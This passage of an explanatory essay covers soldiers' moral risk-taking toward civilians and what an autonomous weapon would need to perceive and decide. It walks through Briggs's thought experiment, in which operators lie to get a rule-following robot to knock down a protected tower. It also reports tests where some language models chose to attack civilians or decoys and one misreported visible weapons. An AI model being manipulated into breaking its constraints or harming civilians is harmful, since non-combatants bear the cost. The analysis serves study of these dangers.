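| 50% | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 67% | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 90% | 45% | 10% | 0.2 |

The table counts one civilian per cellar, so a family of four would multiply the expected harm by four.

Luban argues that if all lives have equal worth, soldiers must not choose a tactic with a ratio above one, because they would be sparing themselves a smaller risk by imposing a larger one on someone else. He also thinks soldiers should accept some tactics with a ratio below one, because taking risks for others is part of their profession, as it is for firefighters, and because the danger to the civilians comes from the soldiers' own weapons. The size of the soldier's own risk also matters. Luban doubts that anyone could demand that Richards run a 50 per cent risk of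 death or injury, but 5 per cent may be reasonable if it saves innocent people.

He does not assume that soldiers can calculate such ratios in most battles, where the best estimate may be "pretty risky". The reasoning is still useful to the patrol, because a soldier tends to imagine what will happen if the man in the doorway is a gunman and forget to ask how often such men are gunmen.

### The exchange over Israeli soldiers

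The most direct argument about soldiers' safety and civilians' safety followed Israel's invasion of Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009. Casualty figures are disputed, but according to McMahan virtually everyone accepts that more than a thousand Palestinians and ten Israeli soldiers died, and most observers think most of the Palestinians were civilians. Asa Kasher, a philosopher who had written the Israeli military's first code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, a general, had published two articles in 2005 that many Israelis believed influenced the conduct of the operation.

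Kasher and Yadlin argued that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that his life is as precious as anyone else's. In their view, a state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. They held that it is responsible for protecting people in territory it effectively controls, including foreigners, but not bystanders elsewhere among whom its enemies have chosen to fight. In those places, they argued, the safety of its soldiers takes priority over that of bystanders.

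Margalit and Walzer replied in May 2009 with a series of imagined cases. In each, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, captures the Israeli kibbutz Manara, and the Israeli army must retake it. In the first case the civilians are Israelis. In the others they are American supporters of Israel, foreign protesters against Israeli policy, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields. Margalit and Walzer held that the soldiers must take the same risks in every case, since the only difference is who the civilians are. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this view the “as-if” thesis, because it holds that an army should fight among foreign civilians as if they were its own.

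The two sides answered each other in The New York Review of Books that June. Kasher and Yadlin called the kibbutz cases a straw man, because Manara is in territory that Israel controls and their guidelines would require police methods there. They also claimed to follow Walzer's version of double effect. They argued that the army had accepted costs in Gaza by distributing leaflets, making more than 150,000 warning calls and firing non-lethal warning shots, and that a cost "does not require jeopardy".

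Margalit and Walzer responded that an army does not control a place it has to attack. They also thought that warnings were not enough. American forces in Vietnam had told civilians to leave areas that were about to become "free fire zones", but some people always stayed because they were old or ill, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army has to find out whether the civilians have gone, and this will probably put soldiers in danger.

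They conceded that a state may take special risks to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did when it freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976. Replying to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues that August, they denied that states generally owe foreigners the same care as their own citizens, such as health care or police protection, and said their claim was about the risks soldiers create when they attack. A later letter in The New York Review of Books objected that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, so death in battle is not an occupational risk for them as it is for professionals.

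McMahan roughly agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but rejects most of their reasons for it. He answers Kasher and Yadlin with an analogy in which his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to save himself even if he harms bystanders. Her duty does not permit him to harm them, and a state's duty to its soldiers does not permit the soldiers to harm bystanders either. He adds that on Kasher and Yadlin's argument, Palestinian fighters could never put their own safety first, however just their cause, simply because they have no state to protect them.

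McMahan argues that soldiers should take risks for civilians because it is their job. If a police officer can stop a beating either by getting hurt himself or by hurting the victim more seriously, he should choose to get hurt, but a passer-by would not have to. This duty also covers conscripts if the conscription is just. McMahan concedes that it may not cover people whom a state has unjustly forced to serve, though he thinks such cases are rare in a just war.

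Unlike Margalit and Walzer, McMahan also distinguishes bystanders from people whom the fighting is meant to save. Suppose a government imprisons 100 civilians and plans to kill 50 of them at random. Soldiers can prevent this with an attack that will kill five of the prisoners or with one that will kill five civilians in a neutral country. McMahan would choose the first, because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, while the neutral civilians gain nothing from either attack. By the same reasoning, the patrol may have slightly more freedom in a village it is rescuing from a massacre than in one it is passing through. But the soldiers' professional duty to accept risk still counts against using that freedom.

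Luban's reply to Kasher and Yadlin depends on two meanings of "protect". An army exists to protect its own people from the enemy, but it owes everyone protection from its own violence. Nobody thinks drivers may be less careful abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners. When Luban asked officers who taught ethics at West Point about using heavy firepower to keep soldiers safe, one wrote that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. A colonel was less sure what to do when civilians help the enemy or soldiers cannot tell civilians from fighters. Luban acknowledges that these few career officers with philosophical training do not represent the whole army.

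The patrol could send a robot up the stairs to the lookout and risk only equipment. If soldiers have a duty to civilians to accept some risk to their own lives, they presumably also have a duty to accept damage to a robot.

### The goatherds

The hardest choices about risk arise when sparing a civilian may give the enemy a chance to attack. In late June 2005, during Operation Red Wings, four US Navy SEALs were hiding on a mountainside in Kunar province, Afghanistan, looking for a militia leader named Ahmad Shah. Local goatherds came across them. One was a boy of about 14, according to Marcus Luttrell, the only one of the four SEALs to survive. The team let the goatherds go. Fighters later attacked and killed the other three SEALs, Michael Murphy, Danny Dietz and Matthew Axelson. They also shot down a helicopter bringing reinforcements, killing all 16 men on board.

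In his memoir *Lone Survivor* (2007), Luttrell describes a debate about whether to kill the goatherds. The team could not reach its headquarters by radio and had no rope to tie the goatherds up. He writes that the men voted, that he cast the deciding vote for release, and that he came to regret it bitterly. He believed the goatherds had told the fighters where the team was.

Several of these facts are disputed. Murphy's father has rejected the story of the vote, saying that his son, the officer in command, would not have let the team vote on such a decision. Estimates of the number of attackers range from about ten to well over a hundred. Mohammad Gulab, the Afghan villager who sheltered Luttrell, told *Newsweek* in 2016 that the fighters had heard the helicopter that brought the team in and had followed the team's tracks. If he is right, killing the goatherds would probably not have saved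 anybody.

The law prohibited the SEALs from killing the civilians, because merely finding the team did not amount to taking part in hostilities. But the SEALs still had to decide whether to release them at once, try to hold them for a few hours, or take them along while withdrawing.

The moral considerations also count against killing them. The goatherds had not yet done anything to make themselves liable, and the SEALs could only guess what they would do. Double effect does not justify the killing, because their deaths would have been the means of keeping them quiet. And if the team could have held them or moved to safety, killing them was unnecessary. Even certainty that the goatherds would report the team would not have settled whether each had lost his rights. An adult who willingly directs an attack makes himself liable, but a boy who talks because fighters threaten him hardly does.

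The strongest reason for killing the goatherds is the number of lives at stake. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would probably have killed them if he had known that 19 Americans would otherwise die. The SEALs did not know that, and a policy of killing every civilian who finds a hidden patrol would kill many who would not have informed the enemy. Holding the goatherds for a time would have been easier to defend, although it was also risky because relatives might have come looking for them.

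### What soldiers say and do

Most of a soldier's moral choices are less dramatic. In 2006 the US Army's annual survey of troops' mental health in Iraq included questions about battlefield ethics for the first time. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Army Surgeon General commissioned the survey at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, and the team worked from 28 August to 3 October. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007).

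*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13 per cent of the soldiers said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 44 per cent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The Sun Journal reported that 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines thought non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

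In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops who had hostile thoughts did not act on them or mistreat non-combatants. The soldiers' own survey answers contradict her, and may understate the problem, since people do not always admit to misconduct, even on an anonymous survey.

The next survey, in August 2007, included 397 soldiers from a single brigade. Although 74 per cent said their training had made clear how to behave towards non-combatants, 30 per cent said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, so knowing the rules was evidently not enough for some of them.

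That winter, commanders gave the brigade a new course in battlefield ethics. It lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from war films, such as a scene in *Black Hawk Down* in which soldiers must decide whether a child is an enemy. Officers led the discussions, each teaching the leaders directly below him. Warner and colleagues reviewed earlier work on ethics training and found that it often concentrated on prisoners, medical care or highly ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to shoot a child who might reveal a secret mission. Few studies dealt with soldiers' everyday encounters with civilians.

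About three months after the course, Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers, whom they had picked at random from the same brigade.

| Soldiers who said that they … | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| met ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
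| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may not have caused the changes. Soldiers might also have learned which answers their officers wanted. Warner and colleagues point out that misconduct usually rises with time in Iraq and exposure to combat, so the improvement is less likely to have happened without the course. Intense combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers took combat into account.

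The ICRC reached a compatible conclusion in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study of armies and armed groups. It found that soldiers are more likely to show restraint if their training connects the law with values they already hold than if it teaches the law alone.

### Does moral reasoning let soldiers do as they like?

Critics may worry that soldiers who reason morally will excuse whatever they already want to do. A soldier who has lost a friend could decide that the lookout deserves to die, or that the medic shares the blame for an unjust war. McMahan's theory seems particularly open to this abuse, because under it some civilians may be liable to harm.

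McMahan argues that the law should prohibit all intentional attacks on civilians. Soldiers judge their own causes badly, he reasons, so a legal permission to attack guilty civilians would lead to the deaths of many innocent ones. He would keep the ban even for soldiers whose cause is just, because they would abuse the permission too, and he cites the British and American bombing of German and Japanese cities as evidence.

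Soldiers on the patrol can therefore use moral reasoning only to choose among acts that the law and their orders allow. Orders can be wrong, and a soldier must sometimes refuse one, but that does not permit him to attack people whom the law protects.

Luban would rather have the officers who write the rules of engagement decide how much risk soldiers should take, because those officers are calmer and their own lives are not at stake. They could decide in advance how close soldiers must get to a house before using a grenade, but only the soldiers outside the house can tell whether they hear a child inside.

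The American writer Paul Fussell, an infantryman in the Second World War, doubted that people who had not seen combat could judge it. Luban agrees that civilians should listen to soldiers about what is reasonable in a firefight. But civilians in the village also have a stake in the answer, and they could equally say that only people who have been under bombardment should decide how much risk villagers must bear. Luban argues that if combat really were beyond moral judgement, no society would be entitled to send soldiers into it.

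## What would a machine have to see and understand?

Whether the patrol may shoot someone, and whether it should, depends on facts about that person. It matters whether the farmer belongs to an armed group, what the lookout is saying into his radio, and whether the fifth man has really stopped fighting. Soldiers find out by looking, listening and drawing on what they know about people. A robot would need sensors and software for the same work, and eight abilities in particular:

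1. Detect a weapon. The robot has to tell the farmer's rifle from a spade or a walking stick.
2. Establish who the person is. The medic may carry the same rifle as any other soldier in his army.
3. Infer what he is doing and why. The lookout's radio call may or may not be part of an attack.
4. Track changes, such as the fifth man's surrender.
5. Know local custom. In some places herdsmen carry rifles as a matter of course.
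6. See through deception. A fighter can hide his rifle, and an informer can lie about a neighbour.
7. Estimate its own uncertainty. The robot has to know how often it is wrong about people like the one in front of it.
8. Find an option short of killing, such as waiting, calling out or fetching a soldier.

Detecting a weapon is the easiest of these to test, and engineers have made good progress on it, but it helps little in the decision about the farmer.

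### From a weapon to a fighter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 adults live in the village and 60 of them are armed. Fifteen of the 60 are fighters, and the other 45 include farmers, shopkeepers and guards. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that all fighters are armed and that they are the only lawful targets. The robot's software detects 95 per cent of weapons and wrongly flags 2 per cent of unarmed people.

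| Group | Number of people | Number the robot flags |
|---|---|---|
| Armed fighters | 15 | 14.25 |
| Other armed people | 45 | 42.75 |
| Unarmed people | 940 | 18.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75.8 |

The robot flags about 76 people, and about 14 of them (19 per cent) are fighters. If it shot everyone it flagged, it would kill about 62 people who are not fighters.

A better weapon detector would not help much. Even a perfect one would flag exactly the 60 armed people, of whom 15 (25 per cent) would be fighters and 45 would be like the farmer.

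The result also depends on how many of the armed people in the village are fighters. If 45 of the 60 were, as might be the case near a front line, 75 per cent of the people a perfect detector picked out would be fighters. If only three were, the figure would be 5 per cent. The rifles would look the same in all these villages, so the robot would need to learn the proportion of fighters from some other source.

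### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 19 or 25 per cent is enough depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a lawful target, *B* the benefit of stopping a fighter, and *C* the cost of a wrongful killing, measured on the same scale. If the robot shoots, the expected benefit is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it holds its fire, count both as zero. Shooting is then the better choice only if

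*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

| Cost of a wrongful killing | Probability needed to shoot |
|---|---|
| One third of the benefit of stopping a fighter | 25% |
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| Ten times the benefit | 91% |
| A hundred times the benefit | 99% |

If a wrongful killing is ten times as bad as stopping a fighter is good, a target must be more than 91 per cent likely to be a fighter before the robot attacks. Someone whom a perfect weapon detector identifies as armed is only 25 per cent likely to be a fighter, which is odds of one to three. Reaching 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one, requires further evidence that is 30 times as likely to come from a fighter as from another armed person. For instance, a behaviour test that recognised 90 per cent of fighters could wrongly pick out no more than 3 per cent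 of other armed people.

No experiment can measure *C* or *B*. Whoever sets them has to decide whether a villager's life counts as much as a soldier's, and whether killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. An engineer who avoids these moral questions still answers them by how he programs the robot. If he programs it to fire at everyone with a rifle in this village, he is in effect treating the harm of a wrongful death as at most a third of the benefit of stopping a fighter.

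The benefit also changes with the situation. Stopping a fighter may save several lives if soldiers are walking beside the robot, but may save only the robot if it is alone, at least until the fighter meets somebody else. *B* is then smaller, so the robot needs to be surer before it shoots.

Some people would reject the calculation altogether. Among people about whom the robot is exactly 91 per cent sure, about one in eleven is innocent, and someone who believes in a right not to be killed may deny that benefits to others can make up for that death. The law does not use the formula either, and it sets no figure for its presumption of civilian status. But a robot that acts on probabilities needs a threshold, so its designers must choose one.

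### Detecting weapons outside the laboratory

The 95 per cent in the example is a reasonable figure for good conditions. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a detector for security cameras that found 90.2 per cent of the weapons in 2,191 images it was not trained on, and 94.3 per cent of its alarms were correct. About four-fifths of those images contained a weapon, whereas only 6 per cent of the adults in the invented village carry one. A smaller share of the detector's alarms would be correct in the village, because there would be proportionally more unarmed people to set off false alarms.

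Guns are harder to detect at a distance. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a standard detector scored 0.497 out of 1 on guns that appeared medium-sized in the picture and 0.209 on small ones. The measure also penalises loose boxes around guns, so the lower score does not mean that the detector missed four out of five small guns. But a rifle on a distant hillside takes up few pixels, so the small-gun score is probably the better guide to how the detector would do with the farmer.

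Drones see people and objects from above, an angle rare in most training pictures. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested programs that look for whatever object a user names, but did not test them on weapons. One program, OWLv2, produced 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. Another, Grounding DINO, was right in 92.6 per cent of its detections, but with one form of instruction it found only 2.3 per cent of the objects. It also tended to draw one large box around several objects close together. A robot could not use a single box around a fighter and the boy next to him to aim at only one of them.

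Newer systems, which describe a scene in words, can fail in stranger ways. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes a model instructed to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. In 91 per cent of cases, the model ended by saying that none of these were visible, sometimes just after it had described a gun. After the researchers reworded the instructions, only 6 per cent of the descriptions contained a negative statement. The problem was easy to fix, but the researchers found it only because they had checked the output by hand.

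### Who is he, and what is he doing?

Some signs of identity are visible. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detection program picking out the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. A camera cannot detect membership of an armed group in the same way. Software could compare the farmer's face with a list of suspected fighters, but the robot would depend on whoever compiled the list.

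Conduct matters more for civilians, because it is how they lose their protection. In *A3Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can work out who is attacking whom. They collected 2,683 short video clips, most showing some kind of aggression, and wrote about 15,000 multiple-choice questions. The easiest questions were about a single fact, such as which person was the aggressor. The hardest were about who had done what to whom, and the wrong options often had the right action but swapped the attacker with the victim or a bystander.

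The 17 models scored below 50 per cent overall and did worst on the hardest questions. They often mistook victims or bystanders for aggressors, with a strong bias towards whoever stood out most in the picture. Larger models and models built for general reasoning did only slightly better. Asking a model to set out the relations between the people before it answered improved its results. The people who labelled the clips checked each other's work and disagreed about who was attacking whom in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, although they left out details on which they could not agree.

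The clips lasted less than six seconds on average and came mostly from social media and security cameras, so the test does not closely match battlefield conditions. A robot on patrol might be able to watch for longer, but it might see a man firing and not the people he is firing at. If robbers attacked the farmer and he shot back, a robot with the same weakness as these models could mistake him for the aggressor.

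Motive is harder still, because the same act can be part of the fighting or have nothing to do with it. Some researchers describe their software as predicting intent, but they may mean something narrower. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) labels an aircraft hostile if it belongs to one of the more threatening types and its movements count as attacking under a set of rules. Scoring well against these labels shows that the software can reproduce them. This may be good enough for aircraft, since an airliner and a fighter jet differ in obvious ways and a flight path is good evidence of what a pilot is doing, but the way the farmer walks across his field with a rifle is much weaker evidence of what he is doing.

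A machine that listens to people can still mistake harmless speech for a threat. In the study of violent video, the researchers first told their software to treat giving orders as a threat. It marked 715 lines of speech as threats, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129. A villager who shouts at the patrol to keep off his crops could set off the same false alarm.

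The robot also needs to know local customs to interpret what it sees and hears. In much of Afghanistan, wedding guests have traditionally fired guns into the air. In July 2002 an American aircraft killed dozens of people in Uruzgan province during a wedding celebration where, according to survivors, guests had been firing into the air. The US military maintained that its aircraft had come under anti-aircraft fire. Soldiers who know the custom can at least consider the innocent explanation. A robot's training data could include the custom, but the robot would also need to know whether people in the area follow it and whether a wedding is taking place.

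### Surrender and other changes

A robot has to keep checking its conclusions, because a man can surrender while it is aiming at him. Software can already estimate the position of a person's arms from video, but a man with raised hands may be surrendering, waving to a friend or reaching for a roof beam. A man on the ground may be wounded, hiding or taking aim. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR that she doubts autonomous weapons can use context to understand such signals the way people do (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*).

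There seems to be no public test of how well machines recognise surrender comparable to those for weapons and fights. The 2021 paper on humanitarian uses of AI described recognising protective symbols and basic signs of surrender as "easy to difficult, but not impossible", which is a judgement about what engineers could achieve and gives no error rate. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often launch autonomous weapons from too far away to see a red cross at the point of impact. The weapon itself would have to recognise the emblem and then destroy itself or ask a human to call off the attack.

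The philosophers Steven Umbrello and Nathan Gabriel Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that the machine would also have to consider its own strength. Under Article 41 of the Protocol, a person "in the power of an adverse Party" is hors de combat even if he has not surrendered. They imagine a column of tanks in the desert that meets a platoon of healthy Iraqi soldiers with rifles but no radio. The Iraqis cannot harm the tanks or call anyone who could, so in Umbrello and Wood's view they are hors de combat and the tank crews may not attack them. If foot soldiers are travelling with the tanks, the Iraqis are lawful targets because they can shoot at those soldiers.

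On this view, an armoured robot might have to spare a lone enemy rifleman, but could shoot him if it had soldiers beside it. Umbrello and Wood conclude that each type of autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard. If the robot told the rifleman to put down his weapon, he would have to obey or lose his protection, so the robot would also need to judge whether he had understood.

Many lawyers would probably resist this reading, because armies lawfully bomb soldiers who have no defence against aircraft and may attack a supply train far from the front. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer to the train example and accept that people can reasonably disagree about when one side is in the other's power. But even on a narrower reading, a robot cannot tell whether a man is in its power by looking only at him.

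### Briggs and the soda-can towers

People may also try to mislead the robot. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs shows how much trouble this can cause even if the robot's ethical rules are perfect. He imagines a room with several towers of coloured soda cans and a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent. Because the rule is so simple, any wrong act must come from what the robot believes about the room.

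The robot refuses when the operator tells it to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then turns it to face the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it drives through the cans. Nobody had told it that driving forward would destroy the tower. A programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an act are relevant without examining all of them. A military robot that tried to consider every possible trick might not act in time to defend anyone.

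Briggs then lets the operator lie. His next robot, which he calls GI-1 for "gullible idiot", accepts whatever the operator says as true. It refuses to hit the red tower until the operator claims its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. This lie fails on GI-2, which relies on its sensors when they contradict the operator. The operator instead tells GI-2 that the owner has given him the tower. GI-2 can't check this claim with its sensors, so it accepts it and knocks the tower down.

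In Briggs's last design, the robot no longer accepts what the operator tells it once he has given an unethical order. This stops a liar from deceiving it with further claims, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which, because it rejects his explanation too. To treat the two differently, the robot would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that his order would break it, and whether he still wants the robot to go ahead. Briggs suggests that it could ask. If the robot replies that going straight will knock down the red tower, an honest operator may apologise and change his order, but a liar can simply lie again. Briggs does not claim to have a solution to this.

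On the patrol, the same weakness could get the farmer killed. A neighbour who wants his land might tell the patrol that the farmer is a fighter. The robot could have an excellent rule against attacking civilians and still kill him, because the rule protects him only if the robot classifies him as a civilian. A robot designed to disregard what people tell it would ignore the neighbour, but it would also ignore a villager who said truthfully that the man with the rifle was only guarding his animals.

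An enemy can also deceive a machine visually. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), AI models directed a team in a simulated chase and had to tell hostile drones from civilian decoys by their images. Over 80 games, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a pursuer after a civilian drone 134 times, more often than the other two models, and caught the fewest real opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest capture rate. These were small models from 2025, and larger ones may do better. But a human enemy would adapt his disguise to whatever had fooled the robot before.

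### Uncertainty and options short of killing

The threshold of 91 per cent is useful only if the robot's probabilities are accurate. Suppose it gives each of 100 people a 95 per cent probability of being a fighter, but only 80 of them are. It will shoot them all because 95 per cent is above the threshold, although the true figure of 80 per cent is below it. The chance of error also grows when a decision rests on several judgements. If the robot has to be right about the weapon, the person's identity, what he is doing and whether he is still doing it, and is 95 per cent reliable on each, it will be right about all four only 81 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

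Engineers can measure such errors only on cases where they know the answer, and those cases have to resemble the place where the robot will work. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) examined a public collection of 2,898 thermal images for software that finds people. The images appear to come from 39 blocks of recording, and every block supplied images for both training and testing. A program can therefore score well because it was trained on much the same scenes. Its score may be a poor guide to how often it will be wrong in a village that wasn't in the training images.

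A robot that is unsure whether an armed man is a fighter can call out to him instead of shooting or doing nothing. Suppose that half of all fighters would then drop their weapons or leave, so that calling out achieves half the benefit of shooting a fighter, and that it does no harm if the man is not one. Shooting then gains only the other half. If a wrongful killing is still ten times as bad as stopping a fighter is good, the threshold for shooting rises from 91 to 95 per cent. If calling out achieves nine-tenths of the benefit, the threshold is 99 per cent. A robot that cannot consider calling out will therefore shoot people it should have spared, even if its probabilities are perfect. Calling out would achieve very little against the villager who is already firing from a window, so the threshold in his case would hardly change.

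*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets out rules for an automated checkpoint that follows this approach. The system must identify unknown people before it escalates, try to calm the situation before it uses force, and keep to defensive monitoring if someone's intent is unclear. If it suspects that non-combatants are present, it should only watch and report. These rules are sensible, but they allow lethal force once sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and somebody still has to build sensors and software that can confirm it.

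### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August *The New York Times* reported that the drone's onboard software had chosen its final target without a human pilot.

People did choose the petrol station. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), an operator programs the drone to fly to a place, and the software then looks for an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. The drone never reached a tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

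Ukrainian investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Air defence officials detected no radio signals from the group of about six that the drone was flying in. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its contents, which included terrain images for navigation and code that specified which kinds of objects to attack.

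The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but nobody steers a drone flying to fixed coordinates either. The code is stronger evidence that the software could select a target. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. It is also hard to tell from the published evidence whether the software had already picked out a tank when the drone hit the wall.

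If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it was built to select its own target. Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) can still mislead readers into thinking that no human chose where to attack. That November, NPR reported that AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine were still under remote human control, which conflicts with the account of the July strike.

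Claims that the strike was a first also need care. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Her description does not rule out earlier killings by such weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, later told *The New York Times* that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed soldiers in autonomous mode that year.

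The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone had a much easier task than the patrol's robot would have. It had to recognise a propane tank, which has a standard shape, whereas the robot would have to judge whether a person was surrendering and why they were there. Even so, Ukrainians have tried to confuse the drones by propping plastic sheets at odd angles around such tanks. None of the published findings suggests that the drone could recognise the people sheltering by the wall, or that it would have turned away if it had.

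## How have machines been built to resolve such conflicts, and how well do they do?

Engineers have tried two main ways of making machines follow the rules of war. Some write the rules into software that checks each action before the machine takes it. Others use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, including the law, that can respond to situations nobody programmed them for. Written rules work as intended if the machine has the right facts about the person it faces. Language models need less preparation, but in one test some of them chose to attack civilians, even though they do well in exams on the law.

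### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which he developed between 2007 and 2009, is the best-known attempt to write the rules down. After other parts of a robot's control software find a target and propose an attack, the governor allows or blocks it. Arkin told Weng that the governor was a "bolt on component", so engineers could add it to an existing system.

The governor works from two lists of constraints. The forbidding constraints come from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. For example, the robot may not shoot a civilian or someone who has surrendered, fire outside the area that the rules of engagement designate, or destroy a mosque or church. The obligating constraints come from the commander and specify what the robot must attack on a particular mission.

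Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should use lethal force only when it is both permitted and obligated to. If the robot comes across an enemy truck that nobody has told it to attack, it must leave the truck alone, although a soldier could lawfully fire on it. This rule makes the robot more restrained than the law requires. It also makes responsibility easier to trace, because every attack depends on an obligation that one person wrote and another accepted.

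The governor also estimates the harm to bystanders. A person decides beforehand how important the target is, which affects how much incidental harm is acceptable, and the software selects a weapon that will destroy the target without doing more damage than necessary. Suppose the limit is two expected civilian deaths. If a bomb would probably kill five civilians and a small missile one, the robot may use the missile. If the missile would kill three, the robot must not fire unless the commander had raised the limit to four by rating the target more highly. The law contains no such numbers, so whoever sets them makes much of the proportionality judgement before the robot is deployed.

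In symbols, the governor permits an attack *x* only if

∀*c* ∈ F ¬*c*(*x*) ∧ ∃*g* ∈ G *g*(*x*) ∧ *D*(*x*) ≤ *L*(*x*).

F is the list of forbidding constraints and G the list of obligating ones. The formula holds when no constraint in F forbids the attack, at least one constraint in G requires it, and the expected incidental harm *D* is within the limit *L* for that target. A single prohibition blocks an attack even when obligations require it, so the commander's two orders cannot deadlock the robot.

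Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on simulated aircraft. One scenario came from a real event in July 2006, when an American drone filmed about 190 Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. US forces held their fire because their rules of engagement protected cemeteries. In the simulation, the governor also withheld permission to fire. It granted permission for other targets once it found a weapon and a firing position that kept the expected damage within the limit. These demonstrations showed that the software could correctly apply its constraints to facts the simulation supplied, but they did not test whether a robot could establish those facts itself. Arkin told Weng that the project ended around 2010 and that he never intended anyone to field the prototype.

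### The farmer and the surrendering fighter

Suppose the patrol's robot has such a governor, and the commander's obligation is to attack enemy fighters in the village. The governor would need the following information about the farmer and the fighter who has raised his hands.

| Question | Farmer | Surrendering fighter | Who or what supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he in an area where the robot may fire? | Yes | Yes | The commander, before the mission |
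| Does an obligation cover him? | No | Yes | The commander writes the obligation, and recognition software decides whether he fits it |
| Is he a civilian? | Yes | No | Recognition software |
| Has he surrendered? | No | Yes | Recognition software |
| Is the expected harm to others acceptable? | Yes | Yes | A person rates the target, and software estimates the damage |
| May the robot fire? | No | No | The governor |

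The governor gets both cases right, but only its last step involves reasoning about rules. If the recognition software mislabels the farmer or misses the other man's raised hands, the governor may let the robot shoot. The result also depends on how the programmer handles missing information. A program that assumes anything it has not detected is false will classify a man half hidden by a wall as not having surrendered. A more careful programmer would require positive evidence that he is still fighting.

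Even if the obligation kept the commander's original wording and covered all "armed persons", the ban on shooting civilians would still protect the farmer. It would also protect the villager who is firing at the patrol. Arkin described the ban to Weng simply as a rule that the robot should not shoot a civilian it sees. To let the robot defend the soldiers, a programmer would have to add the exception for direct participation in hostilities, and the robot would have to recognise such participation.

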